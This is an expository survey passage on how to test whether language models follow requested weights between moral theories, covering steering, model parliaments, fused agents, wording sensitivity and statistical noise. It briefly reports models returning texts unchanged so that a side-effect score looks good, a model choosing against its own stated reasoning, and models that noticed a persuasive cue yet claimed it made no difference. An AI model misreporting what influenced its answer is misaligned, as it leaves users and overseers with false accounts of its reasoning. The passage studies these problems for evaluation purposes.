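Better prompts fixed only part of the problem. Llama 3.1 8B had a median miscalibration of 0.444 when the prompt added specific editing instructions but no order to leave everything else alone. Orthogonality stayed high with every wording. Chang and colleagues also tried a numerical scale from 1 to 10, which helped only slightly. Taking the best of four attempts lowered the median error to 0.404, below the 0.429 that GPT-4.1 achieved in one attempt, but each further doubling of the attempts lowered it by at most 0.031. Choosing the best attempt is also easy only when a formula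 can score the attempts, and for ethical theories it would require a grader that testers trust.

Newer models still misjudge some properties badly. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash. They came within 7 to 12% of the requested length on average, but only 21 to 32% of their texts had the requested reading level. Texts for the two hardest levels were 9 to 12 school grades too hard, and those for the two easiest were 2 to 3 grades too easy. These models exaggerated the request, whereas the models in the emotion experiment understated it. Accuracy on one property is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on another, and a tester can't assume that a model which matches a requested length well will also follow theory weights well.

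Chang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. They simplified the task to changing either difficulty or formality while keeping the other fixed. These averages over 1,024 requests on new texts aren't comparable with the earlier medians, which come from requests to change three properties at once.

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
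|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Reward for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Reward for low orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Reward for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The untrained model's miscalibration was 0.986, close to the score of exactly 1 that a model would get by changing nothing. The model returned 13% of the texts unchanged. Copying has no side effects, so it also made the model's orthogonality score misleadingly good. Training on the full error removed the copying and cut miscalibration by 70%, while orthogonality rose slightly.

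Rewarding a model only for changing difficulty by the right amount led to more unwanted changes in formality, which the reward did not penalize. Rewarding it only for avoiding side effects made it less accurate at reaching the requested difficulty, which the reward did not measure. Training a model to reproduce a 70% share of utilitarian reasons, and rewarding nothing else, could cause the same problem.

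After training, the model handled requests to move difficulty and formality in opposite directions about as well as requests to move them together, mostly because it got worse at the second, easier kind. Average orthogonality (lower is better) rose from 0.216 to 0.322 on requests that moved them together, and fell only from 0.330 to 0.317 on requests that moved them in opposite directions. The gap therefore shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, but this is only weak evidence that training helped the model control difficulty and formality separately.

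In one example, the trained model made a news story less formal by adding filler words and exclamations. The average sentence grew from 23 words to 33, which raised the measured reading level from grade 9.9 to 12.6, though many readers would find the chatty version easier to read. Exact formulas remove disagreements between judges, but like counts of theory names, they can raise or lower scores because of features that matter little to the user.

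### What counts as a side effect of a theory weight

Suppose the daughter first asks for a 50/50 mix and then for 70% utilitarianism. If the utilitarian share of the reasons rises only to 60%, the model has made half the requested change, and its miscalibration is 0.5. If the share reaches 70% but the new answer is colder, urges her three times to see a counsellor, or claims that her father will certainly never learn the truth, changing the weight has had side effects that a plot of realised share against requested weight would not show.

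A higher weight on utilitarianism should make an answer discuss consequences more, and may well change the act it recommends. The tester has to decide beforehand which changes the theory justifies. Factual claims are the clearest example of what should stay the same. The chance that the brother later contradicts the lie doesn't depend on anyone's moral theory, so a tester could ask the model to estimate it at each setting and check whether the estimate moves with the weight. Tone and the number of warnings are harder to judge, but they should also stay roughly constant unless the user asks otherwise.

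With three theories, the split also applies to the weights. Suppose the user moves from 50% utilitarianism, 30% deontology and 20% virtue ethics to 70/10/20, and the measured shares go from 50/30/20 to 60/10/30. The requested change is (20, −20, 0) and the actual one is (10, −20, 10). Miscalibration is 0.25 and orthogonality is 0.5. Deontology's share fell by the requested 20 points, but half of that went to virtue ethics, whose share should not have changed.

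Plotting caution or warmth alongside theory shares requires a choice of scale, because doubling every caution score would double the apparent side effect on caution. Chang and colleagues scaled each property by its spread in ordinary texts. A tester could similarly scale caution by its spread in the model's unsteered answers.

Activation steering has a side effect that follows from simple geometry. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, found that steering vectors for four values in climate debates, including social justice and duties to the future, had similarities of 0.70 to 0.85. Take two vectors of length 1 with a similarity of 0.7, and add 0.7 of the first and 0.3 of the second. The activations then move by

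0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.91 along the first vector

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79 along the second

A 70/30 request has become about 54/46. If the vectors were as similar as Xu and Sun's Kantian and utilitarian ones, the resulting split would be close to 50/50.

Pan and colleagues correct this by solving for the amount of each vector that produces the requested movement. In the example, the solution is to add 0.96 of the first vector and subtract 0.37 of the second, because the first already produces more than the requested 30% movement along the second.

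The correction is exact inside the network but changed the text only modestly. Pan and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 3B towards one value at a time, and judges compared each answer with an unsteered one. Without the correction, the steered answer put more emphasis on the target value in 55.2% of comparisons and on the other values in 49.4%. With the correction, these figures were 56.8% and 42.9%. Since 50% means no change, the correction mostly worked by pushing the other values below their normal level. This reduction is a new side effect for a user who wanted more social justice and no other change, but it is part of the request for a user whose weights must add up to 100%.

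## Separate verdicts combined by a stated rule

A developer can also have a language model assess the options under one theory at a time, then use ordinary software to combine the assessments according to the weights. The model doesn't have to interpret a weight such as "70%", and a tester who has the assessments can compute the expected answer.

*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) describes a simple system of this kind. It combines models based on different theories by maximising expected choiceworthiness, and its output matched common-sense morality better than a single model's. But the experiments were small and included no moral dilemmas, so they are weak evidence of how the system handles cases where the theories conflict.

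### A parliament of language models

Ouwerx and colleagues designed an automated version of the moral parliament. Each theory has a delegate made up of three models. A generator writes an answer that fits the theory, a modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers to fit the theory better, and an evaluator scores any answer from 0 (no fit) to 1 (full fit).

In their example, deontological, utilitarian and virtue delegates must decide how twenty people on a desert island should share a small supply of food. The utilitarian generator proposes portions that match each person's value to the group. The virtue modifier changes this to what each person needs to be productive, and adds that people should donate any extra. The deontological modifier then calls the donation a moral obligation. The other two generators also propose answers, and the other theories' modifiers revise each one in turn.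 The evaluators score all three final versions, and the software multiplies each score by its theory's weight, adds up the results for each answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

This procedure calculates expected choiceworthiness, with every theory's scores limited to between 0 and 1. It involves no vote, although the paper describes delegates who debate and vote. The limit prevents fanaticism, because a theory with 1% of the weight can change a total by at most 0.01. Using the same range for every theory also stipulates how their scales compare.

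The rewriting could produce compromises, but it is also the part that a tester can't predict from the weights. Ouwerx and colleagues worry that a deontological modifier might learn to endorse killing one person to save five because the other evaluators reward it. They therefore propose giving a modifier a bonus for winning only if its own evaluator also scores the answer highly enough.

Discussion can change the outcome even when the participants are identical. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that after six rounds of discussion, groups of identical models approved of violating moral norms more than the same model did alone. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) built panels of AI personas, such as a deontologist and a disability rights advocate, that debate who should get scarce ventilators. Such a panel can bring out arguments that one model would miss, but nobody can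 calculate what it should conclude under a 70/30 weighting.

Ouwerx and colleagues built only the evaluators and did not train a generator or a modifier. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers to moral questions, each with human scores for the three theories, and then had the models score 20 more. The squared errors over the resulting 60 scores totaled between 2.98 and 3.78, so a typical score was off by 0.22 to 0.25. The experiment never used weights to choose an answer.

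The paper's main result is that the evaluators had 57.3% less error than a baseline, but the baseline had little chance of doing well because it saw no examples and gave one number for all three theories. For the answer that lying to prevent harm is acceptable, the human scores were 0 for deontology, 1 for utilitarianism and 0.3 for virtue ethics. The best single number is their average, 0.43, which still has a squared error of 0.53. The human scores were also inconsistent. Two other entries give nearly the same answer about lying, but their deontology scores are 0.2 and 0.3 rather than 0.

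### Using theories to train an agent

In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) went further and trained agents on combined judgments. Their system, AMULED, uses two rounds of reinforcement learning. The agent first learns its main task without moral guidance. GPT-4o-mini then judges the agent's possible actions under five families of theories: consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice.

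The prompt describes all five families and gives a credence of 1.0 to one of them and 0.0 to the rest. The model reasons about the situation and returns a probability for each action, which represents how strongly it believes that the action is best. After five such requests, software fuses the five sets of probabilities into one. During the second round of training, the agent's reward for an action is

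reward = fused probability of the action − λ × (departure from the original behaviour)

The constant λ controls how strongly the agent sticks to what it learned in the first round.

Even a credence of 1.0 in consequentialism doesn't select a single theory. The family includes both classical utilitarianism and ethical egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interests. These two often conflict, and the prompt includes no rule for combining them.

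The fusion method comes from work on combining readings from several sensors, and it sets the weights itself. A theory gets more weight if its probabilities are closer to the other theories' and if it spreads them more evenly over the actions. The software averages the probabilities with these weights, then combines five copies of the average. When all the probabilities are for single actions, this amounts to raising each averaged probability to the fifth power and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

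Suppose there are two actions. Four theories give A 80% and B 20%, and the fifth gives A 20% and B 80%. All five are equally decisive, so only agreement affects their weights. If d is the distance between the two opinions, each of the four has an average distance of d/4 from the others, while the dissenter's average distance is d. The weights are proportional to the inverses, 4/d and 1/d, so each of the four gets 4/17 and the dissenter gets 1/17, or about 6%. The rest of the calculation is:

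- weighted average for A: (16/17) × 0.8 + (1/17) × 0.2 = 76.5%
- after the fifth power: 0.765⁵ / (0.765⁵ + 0.235⁵) = 99.7%

A plain average would have given A 68%. Giving outliers less weight makes sense for sensors, because they all measure the same thing and an outlier is probably faulty. But disagreeing with four other theories doesn't make a theory faulty, and the user might have given that theory 70% of the weight. Dubey and colleagues also describe a weighted average that could use a user's weights directly, but they tested it only with equal weights.

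They tried AMULED on two simple simulated tasks. In one, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid to fetch milk, and should comfort crying babies on the way without waking sleeping ones. AMULED handled the babies almost perfectly but didn't always find an ideal path. Sometimes GPT-4o-mini wrote that a sleeping baby lay to the right and that waking it would violate its moral goals, but still chose to go right, even though going up would have brought the robot just as close to the milk. The fusion software receives only the probabilities, so it can't correct a verdict that contradicts its justification.

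In the other task, a car must avoid collisions, change lanes rarely and rescue grandmothers trapped in traffic. AMULED rescued more grandmothers than an agent trained on simulated human feedback, but fewer than an agent with handwritten rewards, which crashed and changed lanes excessively. AMULED also had more collisions than the agent without moral training. When Dubey and colleagues used only one family of theories at a time, the consequentialist version mostly stayed in its lane and rescued fewer people than the other versions. This is strange for a theory that judges acts by their outcomes, and suggests that the model may have applied the theory badly.

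Fusion usually did better on the moral goals than voting, averaging or taking the highest probability. However, Dubey and colleagues defined those goals themselves, and no human judges rated the agents' decisions. The results support fusion as a way to train a helpful robot, but they aren't evidence that an agent can follow requested weights.

### Weights that change with the situation

A user who asks for 70/30 probably expects that split to apply to every question. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) makes the same assumption for artificial agents by treating their credences as fixed. Szabo and Modgil reject this assumption. People usually state their credences about dilemmas whose outcomes are certain, and Szabo and Modgil argue that those credences shouldn't carry over unchanged to cases in which an agent can't forecast the outcomes well.

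Their proposal starts with a base weight c(t) for each theory t. The context then supplies a factor g(x, t), above 0 and at most 1, for how far one can rely on theory t when judging option x. The adjusted weight is

c(x, t) = g(x, t) × c(t) / (sum of g × c over all theories)

For the firefighting robot, the base weights are 60% utilitarianism and 40% deontology. The robot's forecast of how many lives the insulin would save is poor, so utilitarianism gets a factor of 0.1 for that option. Multiplying its base weight by this factor gives an adjusted weight of 0.06/(0.06 + 0.4), or 13%. A more cautious version uses the smaller of the base weight and the factor instead of their product, which gives 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. For the option of saving the patient, both theories are reliable, so the weights stay at 60/40.

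The same idea can apply to whole situations. Suppose a user who wants 70/30 asks about two lies, one to protect a surprise party tomorrow and one to business partners about a plan whose effects will take twenty years to appear. If the model's forecasts warrant a factor of 1 for the party and 0.2 for the plan, utilitarianism's weight stays at 70% in the first case but falls to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.3), or 32%, in the second. A tester who expected 70/30 in both cases would wrongly fail a model that made this adjustment. Context can also count against rules. If an ambulance needs to enter a park that bans vehicles, Szabo and Modgil would lower the weight on a theory that applies the ban literally.

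*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) offers some support on different grounds. It treats ethical theories as efficient strategies for different kinds of problems under limited resources, not as rival accounts of moral truth. If this is right, the best mix would depend on how much the decision demands of the agent.

But a careful utilitarian already discounts doubtful benefits, so lowering the theory's weight as well might count the same doubt twice. The robot example suggests a reply. The robot wrongly expects the blockade that makes insulin scarce to continue, and it lacks the computing power for the fuller analysis that would correct this. An agent can't properly discount an error it doesn't know about, but someone who sets its weights in advance might be able to allow for it.

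The example also doesn't show that the adjustment matters. Utilitarianism gives the insulin a score of 1 and the patient 0, while deontology gives the insulin 0 and the patient 3. The cautious adjustment lowers the insulin's total from 0.6 to 0.2 and leaves the patient's at 1.2, so the robot saves the patient with or without it. The adjustment would change the choice only if the deontological score for the patient were between 0.5 and 1.5.

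Giving each option its own weights causes a more serious problem. In another version of the case, act utilitarianism scores the insulin at 1 and the patient at 0, while a theory that mixes rules with utilitarian calculation scores them at 4 and 3. Both prefer the insulin. The weights are 60/40 for the insulin and 13/87 for the patient, so the totals are

insulin: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2

patient: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61

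and the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in most or all groups reverses in the total. In a well-known example from Berkeley, women had a lower admission rate than men overall but a higher rate in most of the largest departments, largely because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. They conclude that the robot's choice is acceptable.

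The comparison makes the result less surprising, but it doesn't justify the choice. Adding 10 to both of act utilitarianism's scores changes none of its preferences and could never affect the decision under ordinary expected choiceworthiness. Here, however, it changes the totals to 8.2 for the insulin and 3.9 for the patient, which reverses the choice. Weights that differ between options therefore require a meaningful zero point for each theory as well as a common unit. Applying one adjusted set of weights to the whole decision removes the need for a zero point and ensures that an option every theory prefers always wins.

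Testers must also fix the factors in advance. Szabo and Modgil prove that, with suitable factors, either version of their adjustment can turn any starting weights into any others, as long as none is zero. Someone who chose the factors after seeing the model's response could therefore excuse almost any answer. Asking the user is safer. In Szabo and Modgil's example, an assistant reminds Sally that she usually prefers good-value hotels. She replies that carbon emissions matter more on this trip because she will hardly be in the hotel, and the assistant can remember this for later.

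### Comparing a direct mix with a computed one

Testers can also use separate assessments to check a model that combines the theories itself. The tester fixes a list of options and has the model score each one at 100/0 and again at 0/100, in separate conversations. Software combines these scores into a 70/30 answer under a stated rule. The tester then asks the model directly for a 70/30 answer and compares it with the computed one. AMULED's prompt could serve for both steps because it already has a place for each theory's credence, which can be set to 1.0 and 0.0 or to 0.7 and 0.3. No published study seems to have made this comparison for ethical theories.

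The scores have to measure how strongly a theory favours an option, since verdicts alone can't determine a weighted sum. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) collected acceptability scores from several models for each scenario and theory. A score near 0.5 indicates ambiguity. These scores can vary a lot between models, so the tester should use the same model for all three requests.

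The tester should also repeat each request, because a model's answers may contradict each other. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three small open models about the same situations in three different ways, under one theory at a time, and translated the answers into formal logic to look for contradictions. Up to 78% of the comparisons contained one, depending on the theory and the scenario. Some of these contradictions may be harmless, since the different versions also raised slightly different moral tensions. But a combined verdict computed from one answer per theory could easily depend on how the question happened to be worded.

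Here are three invented cases, with scores from −10 to +10 and expected choiceworthiness as the rule. The last column shows how often the model picked each option when asked directly for a 70/30 answer.

| Case | Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Computed total at 70/30 | Direct answers (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A landlord has forgotten to charge a month's rent | Tenant reminds her | +2 | +8 | 3.8 | 20 |
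| | Tenant stays quiet | −1 | −6 | −2.5 | 0 |
| A pupil's diary may name her bully | Teacher reads it | +3 | −9 | −0.6 | 19 |
| | Teacher leaves it closed | 0 | +3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| An employee about to take out a mortgage will soon lose his job, which is still confidential | Manager tells him | +8 | −6 | 3.8 | 12 |
| | Manager says nothing | 0 | +3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| | Manager advises him to wait, without saying why | +6 | 0 | 4.2 | 8 |

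The direct and computed answers match for the tenant, but this is an agreement case, so it could only expose a badly confused model.

For the teacher, the rule favours leaving the diary closed, but the model almost always recommends reading it. The model could be following the heavier theory instead of adding up weighted scores, which the tester can check by varying the requested weight. A model that follows the heavier theory would switch to reading the diary at 50% utilitarianism, while one that uses the weighted sum would switch at 12/(12 + 3), or 80%. If the model switched at 65%, neither rule would fit. It might be scoring the intrusion as less bad when it considers both theories together, which the tester could check by asking for the scores again in the mixed prompt. Stating the rule in that prompt would also show whether the model can follow it when told to.

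The apparent mismatch in the manager's case may not be real. Suppose the model, answering as a deontologist, scored telling the employee five times and gave −8, −7, −6, −4 and −3. The table uses the middle score, −6. If the other scores stay the same, telling him wins whenever this score is above −4.7, which happens in two of the five runs, and advising him to wait wins in the other three. The computed answer is therefore too unstable for the model's 12 to 8 split to count against the model. A tester should compute the mix for every combination of repeated scores and report how often each option wins.

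A high rate of agreement across many stable conflict cases would show that the model's mixed answers are consistent with its own single-theory answers under the chosen rule, but not that those answers or the rule are right. A model that wrongly treated deontology as favouring comforting lies in both conditions would still pass. When the answers disagree, the test doesn't show which is better.

The closest existing evidence comes from models that judge texts. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 models compared pairs of responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, and separately picked the better response overall. A weighted sum of a model's attribute judgments predicted its overall choice about 82% of the time, even with weights fitted to that model's choices. Tests of ethical theories have to use the requested weights instead, so agreement will probably be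 lower, even for a fairly coherent model.

Cao and colleagues also found that software controlled the weights better than instructions did. Fitting new weights to outside preference labels, without changing the attribute judgments, raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. When they compared the two methods using the same six attributes, software weights did better on three of four models and about as well on the fourth. But the instructions named the attributes without giving percentages, so a prompt with explicit weights might have done better.

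A developer who mainly wants the weights to be followed could therefore skip the direct request and always use the computed answer. But the software can choose only from the options on its list. A model that answers freely might suggest that the teacher ask the pupil who her bully is, but if that option isn't listed, the computed answer would still be to leave the diary closed.

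## A change of priorities, or an effect of wording and shortcuts?

Suppose a model gives the utilitarian verdict in 60% of conflict cases at one setting and in 70% at the next. The increase could mean that welfare now counts for more in the model's decisions. It could also mean that the model has switched to answering an easier question, such as which option helps more people, or that the new prompt changed the verdicts for reasons unrelated to the theories it names.

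### A shortcut that looks like a new priority

*Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (Ji, 2026) shows how easily a tester could make the first mistake. In weight-space programming, a language model reads a neural network's parameters, also called weights, and proposes changes to them. Activation steering, by contrast, leaves the parameters unchanged. Ji asked whether such an edit could change how a network trades off keeping a promise against helping more people.

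The networks in the main experiments are tiny and do only the experimental task. In the first experiment, the network reads about two workshops, but a community group can run only one of them. For example, the group might have promised to run a workshop for 2 people when it could instead run one for 5 that it hadn't promised. The network answers one of three questions: which workshop the group should choose, which keeps the promise, or which helps more people. Ji trained 12 networks to put the promise first.

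Each question has its own small set of parameters. The edit copies the set for "which helps more people?" over the set for "which should the group choose?". The network's recommendation is then the same as its answer to the factual question. Before the edit, all 12 networks recommended keeping the promise in every case where that conflicted with helping more people. After it, they all recommended helping more people in every such case.

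Ji used three checks to catch a false success:

- The factual questions show whether the network can still tell which workshop keeps the promise and which helps more people.
- In agreement cases, the old and new policies favour the same workshop, so the recommendation should stay the same.
- Swapping the labels A and B shows whether the network prefers a workshop or just a letter. A network that always answers "B" picks the larger group in half of all presentations, but never in both orders of the same case.

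These checks do catch some bad edits. In an earlier pilot, Ji moved a similar network's parameters a long way in the direction that one step of ordinary training would have taken them. The edit looked completely successful on the conflict cases, where the network chose the larger group every time, in both orders. But the network could identify the promised option only 39% of the time and got only 71% of the agreement cases right.

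However, the copied parameters passed all three checks with scores of 100%. A different set of conflict cases exposed them. Ji rescored the same answers against a policy of keeping the promise if the other workshop would help only one or two more people, and breaking it if the difference is three or more.

| | Chose the larger group (gap of 3 or more) | Kept the promise (gap of 1 or 2) |
|---|---|---|
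| Before the edit | 0% | 100% |
| After copying the factual answer | 100% | 0% |
| After random changes of the same size | 0.6% | 96.7% |

The last column shows that the original test could not distinguish a new trade-off from no trade-off, because every conflict case rewarded the same response. It doesn't count as a failed attempt, since the edit wasn't designed for this policy.

A prompt that requests 70% utilitarianism could have the same effect if the model responds by picking whichever option helps most. To detect this shortcut, a tester needs conflict cases in which deontology should still win at 70%. The father who insists on a yes or a no is such a case under expected choiceworthiness, because his daughter should lie only if the weight on utilitarianism is above 75%. If every test case switched to the utilitarian answer below 70%, a model using the shortcut would get a perfect score.

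### Editing the trade-off itself

In the second experiment, the network works out how many people each workshop would help and whether the group has made an ordinary promise or a formal pledge. It then adds a bonus to the number for the workshop the group committed to, and picks the workshop with the higher total. Training produced bonuses of about 12 for a promise and 24 for a pledge. In the test cases, the numbers of people helped differed by at most six, so a network that read the cases correctly always kept the commitment.

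Ji lowered the bonuses to 2.5 for a promise and 4.5 for a pledge. A promise to 3 people then scores 5.5, which beats an unpromised workshop for 5 but loses to one for 6. A pledge to 3 people scores 7.5, which beats an unpromised workshop for 6 but loses to one for 8. One edited network made all four of these choices, in both orders.

| | Promise kept (gap 1–2) | Promise broken (gap 3–6) | Pledge kept (gap 1–4) | Pledge broken (gap 5–6) |
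|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 91.7% | 8.3% | 100% | 0% |
| New bonuses | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Copying the factual answer | 0% | 100% | 16.7% | 83.3% |

The new bonuses and the shortcut have the same scores wherever the larger group should win. Only the small gaps separate them.

The remaining errors had little to do with priorities. In every wrong answer on the large-gap pledge cases, the network had misread a number, sometimes mistaking a room number for the number of people. Swapping the order of the options also revealed a flaw in the new bonuses. A pledge to 3 people and a promise to 5 both score 7.5, and the software picks the first option in a tie.

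Ji designed this network so that the trade-off had its own visible parameters. A language model has no parameter labelled "bonus for a promise", and Ji leaves open whether anyone could find an equivalent. Attempts to train small models that read whole prompts went badly. One had learned to put commitments first, but when Ji changed the prompt's format, it put them first in both orders in only a third of the conflict cases. Nobody had edited this model, so an unfamiliar format was enough to hide its learned priority.

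### How far rewording moves a verdict

Much larger models also change their verdicts when only the presentation changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. A separate model rewrote each post in eleven ways meant to keep the conflict the same. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. The researchers also report results for 100 of the original posts with different instructions.

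| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs that did not all agree) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| The point of view, for example from "I" to "the main person" | 24.3% |
| Instructions moved from the user's message to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
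| No instructions and no fixed list of verdicts | 55.0% |

Trivial edits change the verdict no more often than running the same prompt again, but the point of view and the answer format matter a good deal. The figure for answer format is probably too high, because another model had to sort the free-form answers into verdicts, and two people who did the same job agreed on only 66% of them.

In one post, a man had asked his anxious girlfriend whether she really wanted tea with caffeine. Three of the four models said no one was at fault. In a rewrite meant to make him look innocent, the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, and three of the four models blamed him.

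Verdicts that blamed no one changed most often under rewriting, 54% of the time, compared with 9% for verdicts that blamed the other party. This makes theory weights harder to test, because the close cases where a modest change in weights should change the verdict are also the ones where wording changes it most.

Other kinds of context have similar effects. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang found that adding emotion to a scenario reversed up to 20% of verdicts, with smaller effects in more capable models. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found significant shifts in nearly all of the 22 models tested. It also found that a model whose default judgments resemble people's doesn't necessarily respond to context as people do.

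### Cues in matched pairs

A flip rate measures how often verdicts change, but not whether they change in the intended direction. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) measured direction by presenting each choice three times: with no cue, with a cue towards option A, and with the same cue towards option B. In one task, models from five families chose which of two groups to save from death, such as 5 young people or 6 old ones. The cues included "I personally would prefer to save [group A]" and a claim about what people preferred in a recent survey.

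A cue shifted the choice rate by 15.0 percentage points on average in this task, 17.7 on a test of social stereotypes and 12.3 on a set of everyday dilemmas. Repeating the prompts without a cue shifted it by only 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points, respectively. In an extreme case, one sentence about what "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would do moved DeepSeek's choice rate from 47% to either 2% or 95%, depending on which group the sentence named.

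OpenAI's GPT-5.2 shows why the cues need to come in opposing pairs. It saved the young group 57% of the time without a cue, 90% when the user preferred the young, and 70% when the user preferred the old. Mentioning either preference made it save the young more often, so the direction of the preference accounts for only the 20 points between 70% and 90%. A tester who tried only the preference for the young would credit it with the full rise of 32 points (calculated before rounding).

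Xu and Sun used a rival theory's steering vector as a control for the same reason. The equivalent for weights in a prompt is to compare 70/30 with 30/70, not just with a prompt that contains no weights. Simply mentioning weights can have a large effect. For example, a request for an even split moved Llama-2 towards deontology.

Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect. These backfires made up 17.7% of the statistically significant effects in the life-saving task and 10.5% in the stereotype test. Where models showed their reasoning in the life-saving task, they often seemed to be correcting for what they took to be an attempt to make them discriminate. Asking the model afterwards is little help, because in 78% of the backfires that Blandfort and colleagues followed up, the model identified the cue but said it had made no difference. In the everyday dilemmas, only 0.2% of significant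 effects backfired. This is encouraging because the cues there named values instead of groups of people, which made them the most similar to a request to follow a theory.

### Switching on extended thinking

Turning on extended thinking can also change a model's answer. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* compared the majority answers of five model families with thinking on and off. The models labelled their own reasoning without being asked to follow a theory, so the labels show which theory each one names by default. Utilitarianism and deontology made up at least three quarters of the labels in every family. Gemini 3 Flash named utilitarianism about 59% of the time. Without thinking, GPT-5.5 named deontology more often than utilitarianism, 41% to 30%. DeepSeek-V3.1 was close to even, at 46% to 43%. The proportions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 barely changed with thinking.

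| | Verdict changed with thinking | Named theory changed with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% |

The named theory also varied between runs in the same mode, so thinking may have caused only some of these changes. Claude and Qwen aren't directly comparable, because Claude used an average of 33 tokens (words or word fragments) for thinking and Qwen used 2,639.

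To judge whether a change in a theory's share is noise, a tester needs to know how far that share moves when the weights stay fixed. DeepSeek's result shows why the flip rate can't be used instead. DeepSeek named a different theory in 19% of scenarios, but its utilitarian share rose only from 43% to 48% because many of the changes cancelled out. A 10-point rise in the utilitarian share could therefore be more than noise even if the flip rate is 20%.

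### Which changes ought to make no difference

Some changes in a scenario should affect a model's answer, and a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues proposes a roadmap for testing whether models respond to the right ones. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, the paper distinguishes producing appropriate answers (moral performance) from producing them because of the morally relevant considerations (moral competence). A model can perform well when asked one way without being competent. The paper describes models that gave opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed between multiple choice and a brief open reply.

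The roadmap recommends running each scenario in several wordings and formats, and changing both morally relevant and morally irrelevant details. For example, the verdict on a lie to a spouse should depend on whether the lie protects a surprise party, but not on whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday. The researchers also recommend new scenarios, because models have probably read the familiar ones and commentary on them.

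Models can also do better on a scenario because it is familiar. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues in which models generally outperformed non-expert humans on standard vignettes. On new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people. Ji's room numbers caused the same kind of problem on a very small scale.

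For theory weights, the irrelevant changes include the day of the week, the order of the options and the order in which the prompt lists the theories. Rewriting a story in the third person is harder to classify. van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that it can subtly change how responsible someone seems, so some of the 24.3% they report may be a reasonable response to the new text.

### The noise floor

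The noise floor is how much the realised share moves when only irrelevant things change. A rise in that share from 60% to 70% is evidence that the model follows the requested weight only if the rise is larger than the noise floor.

Sampling error is the easiest part to calculate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out the standard formulas. If all the answers are independent and there are n of them at each setting, the standard error of the difference between two shares is

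√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With shares of 60% and 70%, the two numerators are 0.24 and 0.21. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors.

| Answers per setting | Standard error | Measured difference with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 points | 10 ± 13 points |
| 1,000 | 2.1 points | 10 ± 4 points |

With 100 answers per setting, a 10-point rise could easily be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, calculates how many items a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference. For a 10-point difference, the usual approximation gives about 350 answers per setting. With 100 answers, the chance of detecting it is only about one in three.

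Ten answers to each of 100 dilemmas carry much less information than 1,000 independent answers, because answers to the same dilemma tend to agree. If the correlation between those answers is 0.5, the full set is equivalent to 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 180, independent answers, and the margin of error grows from 4 points to almost 10. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions, together with all their paraphrases. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

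Using the same dilemmas at both settings helps because the tester can compare the answers dilemma by dilemma. Suppose 100 dilemmas each get one answer per setting, and 14 verdicts become utilitarian while 4 stop being utilitarian. The utilitarian share still rises by 10 points, but the margin of error is now only 8 points.

Wording adds a second kind of error, and collecting more answers to the same prompt doesn't reduce it. Blandfort and colleagues rewrote the cue "I personally would prefer to save [group]" in ten ways, for example in capitals, with typos or in the passive voice. When the cue favoured the young, GPT-5.2 saved the young group between 79% and 94% of the time across the eleven wordings, including the original. The standard deviation of those rates is 5 percentage points.

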